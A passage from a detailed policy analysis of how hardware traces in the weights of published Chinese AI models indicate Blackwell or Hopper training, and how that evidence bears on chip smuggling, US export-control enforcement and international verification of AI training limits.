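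A Hopper layout in a new model therefore loses more of its value as evidence than a Blackwell layout does. Suppose that, before DePue's report, half of all models trained on Blackwell had a readable Blackwell layout, compared with one in a thousand models trained on other chips. Finding the layout would have multiplied the odds of Blackwell training by 500. Suppose that developers now hide the trace, so only a tenth of Blackwell-trained models have a readable layout, and that a few forgeries have raised the share among other models to two in a thousand. Finding the layout still multiplies the odds by 50. Now suppose that half of all models trained on Hopper have a real Hopper layout and a quarter of those trained on Blackwell have a planted one. A Hopper layout then multiplies the odds of Hopper training by only two. These shares are invented, but the difference between the two cases comes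 from the developers' motives. The difference would shrink if developers had to commit to a seed and a method of generating the values before training.

### Whether publication has ended the method's usefulness

In February 2026, well before DePue's report, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical indicators of American hardware, according to the story in Deccan Herald. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* described this as a plan to scrub "technical fingerprints" from the model. DeepSeek had about two months to remove the indicators before it released V4 in April. Yet DePue could read the layouts of both V4 models, and hundreds of rows in V4-Flash still had their starting values down to the last bit.

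The official may have been wrong about DeepSeek's plans. The official also did not say which indicators the government had in mind, so DeepSeek may have removed other signs, such as references to particular chips in its code or documentation. In either case, DeepSeek overlooked or ignored this trace in V4 when its significance was not widely known, so V4 is weak evidence of what the company will do now. Tom's Hardware covered the technique in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* within two days of the report, and developers can use DePue's public scripts as a starting point for checking their own files before release.

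Developers also have a stronger reason to hide the trace now. Before 19 November 2026, a company that lawfully rented Blackwell chips abroad risked little by publishing weights with a Blackwell layout. Under the new rule on remote access, the same layout could lead investigators to the foreign data center and the exporter that supplied it. The rule and DePue's report, which showed developers how to hide the trace, came out a week apart.

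Developers cannot alter the evidence in copies of older models that people have already downloaded. Every model in DePue's survey came out before its developer could have read the report and responded to his methods. With more computing power, researchers may be able to find the trace in older models where DePue could not.

New releases will also carry old starting values for some time. A developer that was halfway through a training run on 12 November could edit the result, but starting again would mean losing months of work. DeepSeek released V4 16 months after V3. If it takes as long to release another model trained from scratch, it could still be publishing models derived from V4, with its trace, in the summer of 2027.

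Some developers will be careless beyond that, particularly smaller ones that use PyTorch's standard settings. But a company with smuggled chips has more reason to clean its files than one that rented chips lawfully, so future surveys are likely to miss the cases that matter most to export-control officials. A count of Blackwell layouts could fall even as Chinese developers used more Blackwell chips.

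An intelligence agency that discovered the same trace might have kept it secret for this reason, and could have used it to check new models for years. The public would then have had to take the agency's conclusions on trust, as it did with the official's statement in February. DePue gave up much of the method's future value by publishing it, but outsiders can now check his evidence for the models already released.

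## Official statements, trade data and company disclosures

Evidence about Chinese developers' chips also comes from US officials, journalists, customs records and the companies themselves. Developers cannot remove this evidence by editing a weights file, and it covers things a layout cannot show, such as where the chips are and who owns them. However, outsiders can seldom check it as directly as they can check DePue's seeds. The table shows which questions each kind of evidence can answer.

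| Evidence | Type of chip | Number | Place | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Class that generated the starting values | No | No | No |
| US officials' statements | Yes | Not so far | Yes | In part |
| Press reports and financing documents | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Estimates of smuggling | Rough mix | Total for China | China as a whole | No |
| Customs records | Seldom | Mostly as a dollar value | Countries on the route | Sometimes |
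| Developers' disclosures | Sometimes | Sometimes | Seldom | Seldom |

### DeepSeek and the dismantled servers

Eleven months before DePue's report, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips to develop its next major model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the story's unnamed sources said that data centers in countries that permitted the sale installed the chips, and that companies that develop server equipment inspected them there. Smugglers then dismantled the installations and shipped the chips to China, they said.

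According to China Money Network, Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched", and DeepSeek did not respond. *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* (Alleyne, 2025) reports that Nvidia also promised to investigate any credible tip. The denial carries limited weight because the alleged scheme depended on passing an inspection before anyone moved the chips, so Nvidia could have seen nothing wrong even if the story is true.

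On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in a cluster at its data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The Chinese embassy in Washington neither confirmed nor denied the claim. In Deccan Herald's version of the story, the embassy objected to the "expansive use of export controls" and to politicizing trade and technology. Nvidia declined to comment.

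DeepSeek released V4 about two months later, and DePue found Blackwell layouts in both versions. The official and The Information's sources had named the right generation of chip before the release, so they cannot have learned it from the published weights. That makes the rest of their accounts somewhat more credible, but they could still be wrong about where the chips are. Neither account identifies its source, so the two may share one.

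DePue's original estimates for the two V4 models add up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips, which is compatible with "several thousand". However, he assumes that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Blackwell chips, while Hugging Face cites reports that it used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. Any training on Huawei chips would reduce the number of Blackwells DeepSeek needed.

Nvidia's denial and DePue's finding could both be true. Nvidia denied knowing of servers smuggled into China, and the layouts would be the same if DeepSeek had rented Blackwells in another country. Only the official and The Information's sources have said the chips were inside China, and no evidence has been published to support either account.

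### Moonshot's chips in Thailand and Qingyang

In July 2026, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a story on ChinaTechNews.com. The headline presents Moonshot's use of the chips as fact, but Kratsios said only that the company had probably used them for training.

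K3's layout has 152 SMs, which fits the GB300 that Kratsios named but not the B300, which has 148. This match is more informative than a general agreement on "Blackwell". The government could in principle have recovered the layout itself, since K3's weights were already public. But a layout cannot distinguish a GB300 from a GB200 or show that either one was in Thailand, so Kratsios must have had another source for those details, unless he was guessing.

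Financing documents that Bloomberg saw in November describe a different set of chips. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, summarizes them:

- In August 2026 Moonshot agreed to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350 percent above the going rate in the United States.
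- A Beijing company called Lingmeixin, which says online that it distributes DJI drones, owns the servers. It borrowed 200 million yuan to buy them and pledged both the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.
- Lingmeixin bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents do not reveal how that company got them, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

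Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and took no part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia said the firms involved are not its customers and get no support from it, and Super Micro said it does no business with them. Neither reply rules out the deal, because the documents describe a resale between Chinese companies.

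Even if the documents are accurate, the Qingyang servers are not the source of K3's layout. The rental deal came a month after K3's release, and a B300 would have left a layout of 148 SMs. The servers also hold too few chips. DePue later estimated that K3's run used 4,500 chips for two to three months. At the usual eight chips per server, the Qingyang servers hold 256, which would need about three years to do the same work. Moonshot could have used them for further training or to run finished models, but neither use would have changed the layout of K3 or K3.1-Pro. The documents and the weights therefore support separate claims about Moonshot's access to Blackwell, and a mistake in one would not undermine the claim based on the other.

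Several reports describe Moonshot looking for more chips. In July it was reportedly seeking additional Blackwells for Kimi K4, a much larger successor to K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). In November it was reportedly seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe through neoclouds, which are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Moonshot also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center after Washington announced its rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. These reports make foreign rental a realistic explanation for K3's layout, but they concern Moonshot's plans for later chips, not the ones it used for K3.

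The replies from Nvidia, Super Micro, Moonshot and the Chinese embassy all came before 12 November. They address allegations of smuggling and renting, not DePue's analysis of the weights.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Neither the allegations nor the weights show how many restricted chips have reached China in total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in eight-bit operations per second. The central estimate is about a third of China's total.

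Epoch AI calculated the figure in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips come to light, with 25 percent as the middle value. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since 100,000 known chips would imply a total of 125,000 at 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. This method gave a median of 530,000.

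The other calculation starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a total of 700,000. The combined range is narrower than either separate range, partly because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results. The two calculations use some of the same cases, and if they also share errors, averaging makes the estimate look somewhat more certain than it is.

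The publicly alleged cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90 percent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total did. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and the evidence for it is weaker.

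Epoch AI's central estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, roughly half of them Blackwells. That would put about 140,000 Blackwells in China before any of DePue's six models came out. DePue's later estimate for all five training runs is about 12,000. If Epoch AI is even roughly right, enough chips were smuggled to supply every run, but its estimate does not show that any of the four developers used them.

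Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are additional. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research put the overseas share at about 30 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies. If Epoch AI's total leaves out rented foreign chips, its estimate that a third were smuggled applies to the remaining 70 percent. Smuggled chips would then make up about 23 percent of everything Chinese companies use, and smuggled and rented foreign chips together about 53 percent. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) gives a similar figure, "almost half".

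Customs records provide another check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At DePue's price of $70,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap equals the cost of about 46,000 Blackwells.

That conversion is rough because the records do not identify the chips inside the servers. The gap could exclude smuggled servers that China recorded as imports from Taiwan and could include ordinary servers that the two countries classified differently.

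Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. Investigators can use such records to prove that a route exists, but not to measure how much passes along it.

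### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asia and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Grunewald. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of the missing chips were B200s.

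Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Without a public inventory, outsiders cannot tell whether the 50,000 chips were in storage, on their way to a data center or in China. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have been smuggled. Removing the case would cut Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

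The accounts may become easier to check. Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit, and authorities have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia says it is working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). On 28 November, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder.

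Another way to check a buyer's story is to compare the buyer's purchases with the data center power available locally. In the Super Micro case, a company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Such a comparison can suggest that servers did not stay where the buyer said they would, but it cannot identify the developer that used them.

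### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions, but few publish enough information. Hugging Face surveyed 3,876 popular models and found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 (41 percent) and no usable sign of any maker's chips for at least 40 percent. Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38 percent of them, and some of that information did not come from the developer.

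Even these figures overstate how much developers reveal about specific chips. Hugging Face's software counted any mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware. But CUDA runs on both Hopper and Blackwell chips, so an export-control official can learn almost nothing from a mention of it about which chips a developer used. When the evidence was weaker, the software used a language model to decide, which adds some risk of error.

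A developer that names its hardware can supply details that no layout contains, such as the number of H800s DeepSeek used for V3. Moonshot also named the H800 for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, according to Unemployment Labs. But a developer has a reason to stop giving specifics once it starts using chips that need a licence.

### Where the weights and other evidence conflict

The sharpest conflict concerns K3. Moonshot's disclosures reportedly indicate that it used export-grade Nvidia chips, weakened to comply with US rules, and GPUs from another maker. No export-grade Hopper chip would produce K3's 152-SM layout. Moonshot may have generated the starting values on GB200s or GB300s and done most of the training on other chips, or its disclosures may be incomplete. Kratsios's statement supports the second explanation, but he has not published his evidence. Purchase records, rental contracts or training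 logs would settle the question.

The conflict is reversed for Alibaba, which rents chips from Megaspeed. Megaspeed seems to have bought many Blackwells, yet Alibaba's newest readable models have Hopper layouts. Alibaba may have rented only Hopper chips, used Blackwells to run finished models, or trained models that it has not published. The weights alone would therefore give an investigator no reason to suspect that Alibaba might be using Blackwells.

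There is little other public evidence to compare with the weights for MiniMax and Ant Group. Unemployment Labs names only DeepSeek and Moonshot when it describes earlier allegations by officials and journalists. The layouts may be the first public evidence that MiniMax and Ant Group had access to Blackwell, and future disclosures could test that evidence. If DePue is right, records of the hardware used for MiniMax-M3 should show B200s or B300s, and those for Ling-3.1-flash should show GB200s or GB300s.

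## Use in export-control enforcement

A Blackwell layout in a Chinese company's model gives BIS a reason to ask questions. Whether anyone broke the law depends on where the chips went, who owned them and, for some offences, what the people involved knew. Investigators have to establish these facts from records and witnesses.

### From a match to a violation

An investigator who starts with a model file has to answer a series of questions, and the weights help with only some of them.

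| Question | What the weights contribute | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which class of chip produced the layout? | Strong evidence, if AMD chips and a planted layout are unlikely | An independent repeat of the analysis |
| Who generated the starting values? | Some evidence, from comparison with earlier models | The model's development history |
| Did the same class of chip train the model? | Indirect evidence | Training logs, cluster records, staff |
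| Where were the chips? | None | Shipping records, inspections, login records |
| Who owned and supplied them? | None | Invoices, cloud contracts, company registers |
| Did the shipment or rental need a licence? | The class of chip, and a latest date for the developer's access to it | Purchase dates, parent companies, BIS licence files |
| Who knew? | None | Emails, payments, witnesses |

A stronger match between a model's weights and a type of chip would do little to show that the developer used smuggled chips. Suppose an investigator is 99 percent sure that a Blackwell chip generated the starting values and, if so, 90 percent sure that Blackwells then trained the model. If one such training run in four uses smuggled chips, the probability that the developer trained on smuggled Blackwells is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 22.3 percent. Complete certainty about which chip generated the starting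 values would raise it only to 22.5 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show why a genuine invoice for the chips would help a prosecutor more than even a much stronger statistical match.

### Smuggled and rented chips leave the same weights

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen trained a model on 1,000 B200s in early 2026, using PyTorch's standard routine and the seed 1234. It could have obtained the chips in two ways:

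- **Smuggling.** A shell company in Malaysia buys 125 servers with eight B200s each and tells the seller that they will stay there. It then ships them to a data center in China without a licence.
- **Rental.** A Malaysian-owned data center buys the same 125 servers and keeps them. The developer rents them for three months and logs in from Shenzhen.

Each B200 has 148 SMs, so both cases use 303,104 threads for a large array. In both, position 1,000,000 in such an array receives item 3 from thread 90,688, because 3 × 303,104 + 90,688 = 1,000,000. Every other position also matches. If the developer also uses the same data and software, training can add the same corrections, and the two published files can be identical.

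In the smuggling case, investigators could look for a false statement about the servers' destination, a record of a second shipment, and servers with the same serial numbers in a Chinese data center. In the rental case, they would find a contract, monthly invoices and 125 servers still in Malaysia.

The scheme alleged in the Super Micro prosecution is much like the one in the first case. Prosecutors accuse Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw of using a sham company in Southeast Asia to route the servers to China, according to Fortune (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

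Shipping the B200s to China without a licence violates the export rules. The developer can be liable too, because the rules forbid anyone to buy or use an item they know was exported illegally. In the rental case, probably nobody committed a violation in early 2026. BIS did not then enforce a licence requirement for a Malaysian-owned buyer, and it had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. However, BIS warned in a May 2025 policy statement that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer's model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

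### How the new rule treats rented chips

The same rental could be illegal in 2027, because the remote-access rule now requires a licence to supply chips to data centers that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the requirement applies wherever the data center is, and BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

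The rule also covers a data center that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on a Chinese customer. Data centers that already had Chinese customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the limit. Linked data centers count together, which makes it harder for an operator to stay below the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several sites.

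DePue's best estimates for all five training runs are above the 330-chip limit. The lowest is 500 to 600, for MiniMax-M3. But Unemployment Labs gives a range of 200 to 2,000 for that model and 250 to 4,500 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so either run could have fallen below the limit, and it isn't possible to tell from the layouts whether it did.

The new rule does not retroactively make earlier rentals illegal. However, BIS included statements about the legal status of past deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls those statements "significant but contestable", so a data center that rented Blackwells to a Chinese developer before November may still face a legal dispute.

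### Overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, and install them in Malaysia, so the hardware never enters China. The legal status of such purchases was less clear than that of ordinary rental.

In June 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials worried companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Blackwell servers legally in this way. The loophole opened after the administration revised its export rules in May 2025, and new guidance was meant to close it.

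The confusion probably comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that between those dates it was unclear which parts of the rule remained valid, including parts that repeated older BIS guidance.

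BIS now describes the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent as an existing control. A company accused over a purchase between May 2025 and June 2026 could reply that government officials had thought the purchase might be legal. Its defence would be weaker for a purchase made after the guidance.

The weights can help a little with these dates, because a developer must have had access to the chips before it generated the starting values. If the main training run took at least two months, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had started V4, M3 and K3 before June 2026. Any purchases of those chips by a subsidiary would therefore predate the reported guidance. Ant Group could have started Ling-3.1-flash after the guidance, and so could Moonshot have started Kimi K3.1-Pro, if that was a separate run from K3. But both companies could have bought or rented the chips much earlier.

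### What the government must show

The government has three main ways to punish a company, and each requires different evidence.

Prosecutors seeking a criminal conviction must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person willfully violated the rules. Mondaq's *United States Government Steps Up Prosecutions of Illegal Export of Supercomputing Technologies* lists the maximum sentences in one chip case as 20 years for each export-control count, 10 for each smuggling count and 20 for each money-laundering count. A layout does not show intent, so prosecutors could use it only to support other evidence.

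They might also have trouble presenting it to a jury. In deciding whether to admit expert testimony, a federal judge considers, among other things, whether others have tested the method and how often it is wrong. DePue's 24 correct results help, but an independent replication would help more.

To impose a civil fine, BIS needs to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred. It usually doesn't have to prove that an exporter knew it was breaking the law. The fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. At DePue's price of $70,000 per chip, the 1,000 smuggled B200s would cost $70 million, so the seller could face a fine of up to $140 million, but BIS would first have to identify the shipment.

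The new control on data centers, like some other licence requirements, applies only if the exporter has "knowledge". The export regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Under the new rule, data centers and exporters must check who owns their customers. If a data center's customer publishes a Blackwell-trained model, the operator will find it harder to say later that it had no reason to ask what the customer was doing, although the customer may have trained the model elsewhere.

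The third way is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and organizations that generally cannot receive US-controlled goods without a licence. To add a company, a committee of officials from several departments needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee does not have to find a violation. BIS added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, for example, on the grounds that the company's AI research helped China's military modernization.

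A layout is a specific fact, so it could more easily contribute to a listing than to a conviction. On its own, it would still be weak support for a listing, especially if the developer may have rented the chips lawfully. Listing also has a limited effect on a company that already cannot import Blackwells. The main harm to the company would be losing other US goods and suppliers who prefer to avoid listed customers.

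### Bills in Congress

A statute would be harder to undo than BIS's remote-access rule, which the agency can change or withdraw without a vote in Congress. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House has passed it. The Senate had not passed it by 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

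Senators were also considering several other proposals at that time:

- The Commerce Department would track AI chips to make sure that nobody diverts them.
- Congress would review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.
- The United States would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match its restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

Accounts of the chip-tracking proposal conflict. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, says that Congress approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, but ABC News described chip tracking as a pending proposal almost eight months later, so the March vote was probably a step before final passage.

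The tracking bill would provide evidence of where a chip is, which is the main thing the weights lack. Lawler's bill would make location less important, because a Chinese company's use of a controlled chip could require a licence even if the chip never left Malaysia.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, spoke of an urgent need for export-control legislation in a television interview summarized in the committee's *ICYMI* (2026). As of 4 December, Nanos and colleagues expected more legislation. But the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

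### Official action since 12 November

As of 5 December 2026, no known public action by BIS, Congress or prosecutors cites DePue's report. Investigators normally keep open cases confidential, so they may be using the report without disclosing it.

The remote-access rule came out four days after the report by coincidence. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as nearly finished before BIS released it, and a 132-page regulation takes much longer than four days to write. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, and has since returned. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security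 Council had directed the work on the rule.

The same scandal has occupied Congress. On the day DePue published his findings, three House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's general counsel Tim Teter and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to appear, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). It was their second request to Nvidia, so DePue's report cannot have prompted it. Huang testified on 1 December and Teter on 2 December. The select committee's chairman complained in *Moolenaar* (2026) that Teter could not give straight answers about Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

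The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. Its five main findings cover how widely Americans use the models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers copy American models, China's state support and the security risks. None is about the chips used to train the models, although the report would have been a natural place to discuss DePue's work.

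The Megaspeed investigation indicates how long the remaining steps can take. Commerce opened the case in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that ABC News reported. Commerce requested sales records from Nvidia in May 2025, and the next month its agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments still referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

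### Where the method can help

The most practical use is deciding whom to investigate. BIS has limited staff for checks in other countries, and a layout can narrow what they look for. They would look for GB200s and GB300s for Kimi K3, and B200s and B300s for MiniMax-M3. Investigators could combine the chip class with the likely training dates and ask which data centers had enough of those systems at the time and rented them to Chinese customers.

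Officials should not clear a company of export-control violations because its model weights have a Hopper layout. The method is most useful where officials had no lead, as may have been the case for MiniMax and Ant Group.

The second use is to test what companies tell the government. Data centers that apply for licences under the new rule will have to describe their Chinese customers. If an operator says it rents a customer only H200s and the customer then publishes a new model with a 148-SM layout, the operator may have lied, or the customer may have a second supplier. BIS can ask both about this, and a false answer in an investigation is itself a violation. The test works less well on public statements because developers make so few of them, as Hugging Face found.

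Outsiders can also use the weights to check some of what officials say, which is useful because governments usually withhold their evidence to protect their sources. The Decoder reported the official's claim that DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia. A Hopper layout in the company's V4 models would have cast doubt on that claim. The models had Blackwell layouts, which supported the claim about the type of chip but could not show where the chips were.

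Repeated surveys could help measure whether the controls are working by showing roughly when Chinese developers first used each new generation of chips, but they would be a poor measure of how many chips reached China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the 12,000 chips in DePue's later estimate would draw 24 megawatts, or 1.6 percent of that amount. Some of the 12,000 may not even be in China.

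The effect of the new rule will be hard to judge from such surveys alone. Data centers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and a large model takes months to train and refine, so the first models trained entirely after that date will probably appear around the middle of 2027. If Blackwell layouts become rarer then, developers may have lost access to the chips or started removing the trace. If the layouts remain common, some developers could be renting from licensed data centers. BIS could tell these cases apart only by comparing the survey with its own licence files and other evidence of chip use.

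### Two policy readings

People who want stricter controls can cite the six models as evidence that Chinese developers have been getting around the rules. Moolenaar, who holds this general view, welcomed the remote-access rule in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close loopholes that China had used for years. Before DePue's report, Lawler argued that controls on shipments alone let Chinese companies reach American chips through the cloud. The advocacy group Public Citizen puts more of the blame on enforcement, and in its *TIMELINE* it accuses the Commerce Department of mishandling the Nvidia smuggling scandal.

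Critics can take the same six models as evidence that the controls do not work. Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had cost Nvidia sales and encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia has a financial interest in that conclusion. Kozlowskyj, who has no such stake, writes that smugglers have systematically evaded the controls through shell companies, fake compliance audits and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

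How much the finding supports either side depends on how the developers got the chips. If they smuggled them, the existing ban was not enforced well enough, and more inspectors or chip tracking might help. If they rented them abroad, the rules did not cover that use. The remote-access rule addresses renting but does much less about smuggling.

Access to some Blackwells also does not show that the controls had no effect. Judging their effect would require knowing how many chips these developers would have bought without controls, which nobody can observe. The four companies' readable models all had Hopper layouts until April 2026, and Moonshot reportedly agreed to pay several times the US price to rent Blackwells in China. Both facts are consistent with controls that delayed access and made it more expensive without preventing it.

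### Costs of acting on a match

The most serious risk is falsely accusing a developer of smuggling. If one Blackwell-trained model in four involved smuggled chips, an official who accused the developer of every such model would be wrong three times in four, even with a perfect method for reading the layout. Officials could also wrongly accuse a company whose model inherited its layout from another developer's model.

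Even an unproven accusation can harm a company. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that freight forwarders, banks and data center operators face enforcement risk as well as chip makers. Some may drop a customer as soon as its name appears in a report. Before naming a company, officials could check whether its model was built from another developer's, have a second group repeat the analysis and ask the company for its rental contracts.

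Relying on published weights would also put more scrutiny on developers that publish than on those that don't. If publishing weights often led to investigations, some developers might stop, and researchers and businesses would lose access to their models.

Opinions differ on how bad that would be for the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that American companies' dependence on Chinese models will be costly to reverse, so its members might welcome fewer releases. Nvidia would lose business, because people who download open models need chips to run them, as Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) points out. But few developers are likely to stop publishing for this reason alone, since removing the trace is easier.

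## Use in international verification

An agreement between countries to limit AI training would need a way for each side to check that the others were complying. The United States can subpoena an American exporter, but neither it nor China can subpoena a data center in the other country. Anyone can examine published weights without permission, but the weights contain little of the evidence needed to check compliance. Developers would have to agree to provide the rest.

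### What inspectors would have to know

One way to limit training is to set a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the parties can define it as a total number of arithmetic operations or as a processing speed. They also have to specify which types of chip count. Inspectors then have to account for all computing above the threshold. The table compares what they would need to know with what published weights contain.

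| What inspectors need to know | What published weights contain |
|---|---|
| How much computing a training run used | The model's size, but not the amount of training text |
| Which chips did the training | The class of chip that generated the starting values |
| How many chips a country has, and where | Nothing |
| What each chip is doing | Nothing |
| When a training run began | At most, an earliest possible date |

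The computing used to train Kimi K3 is hard to measure because Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on. By the arithmetic behind DePue's chip estimates, training would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations with 20 trillion tokens or 2.5 × 10²⁵ with 40 trillion. If an agreement limited training to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, outsiders could not tell whether K3 had exceeded the limit.

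A layout could sometimes contradict a developer's account of when it trained a model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, distinguishes agreements that allow only inference (running permitted models) from those that allow training within limits. Suppose an inference-only agreement took effect in January, and in June a developer published a model that it said it had finished the previous year. If the model had the layout of a chip that first went on sale in March, the developer must have started it after the agreement took effect, unless it had planted the layout. A Blackwell layout would not contradict the developer's account, because those chips have been available for too long.

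### Records that developers agree to keep

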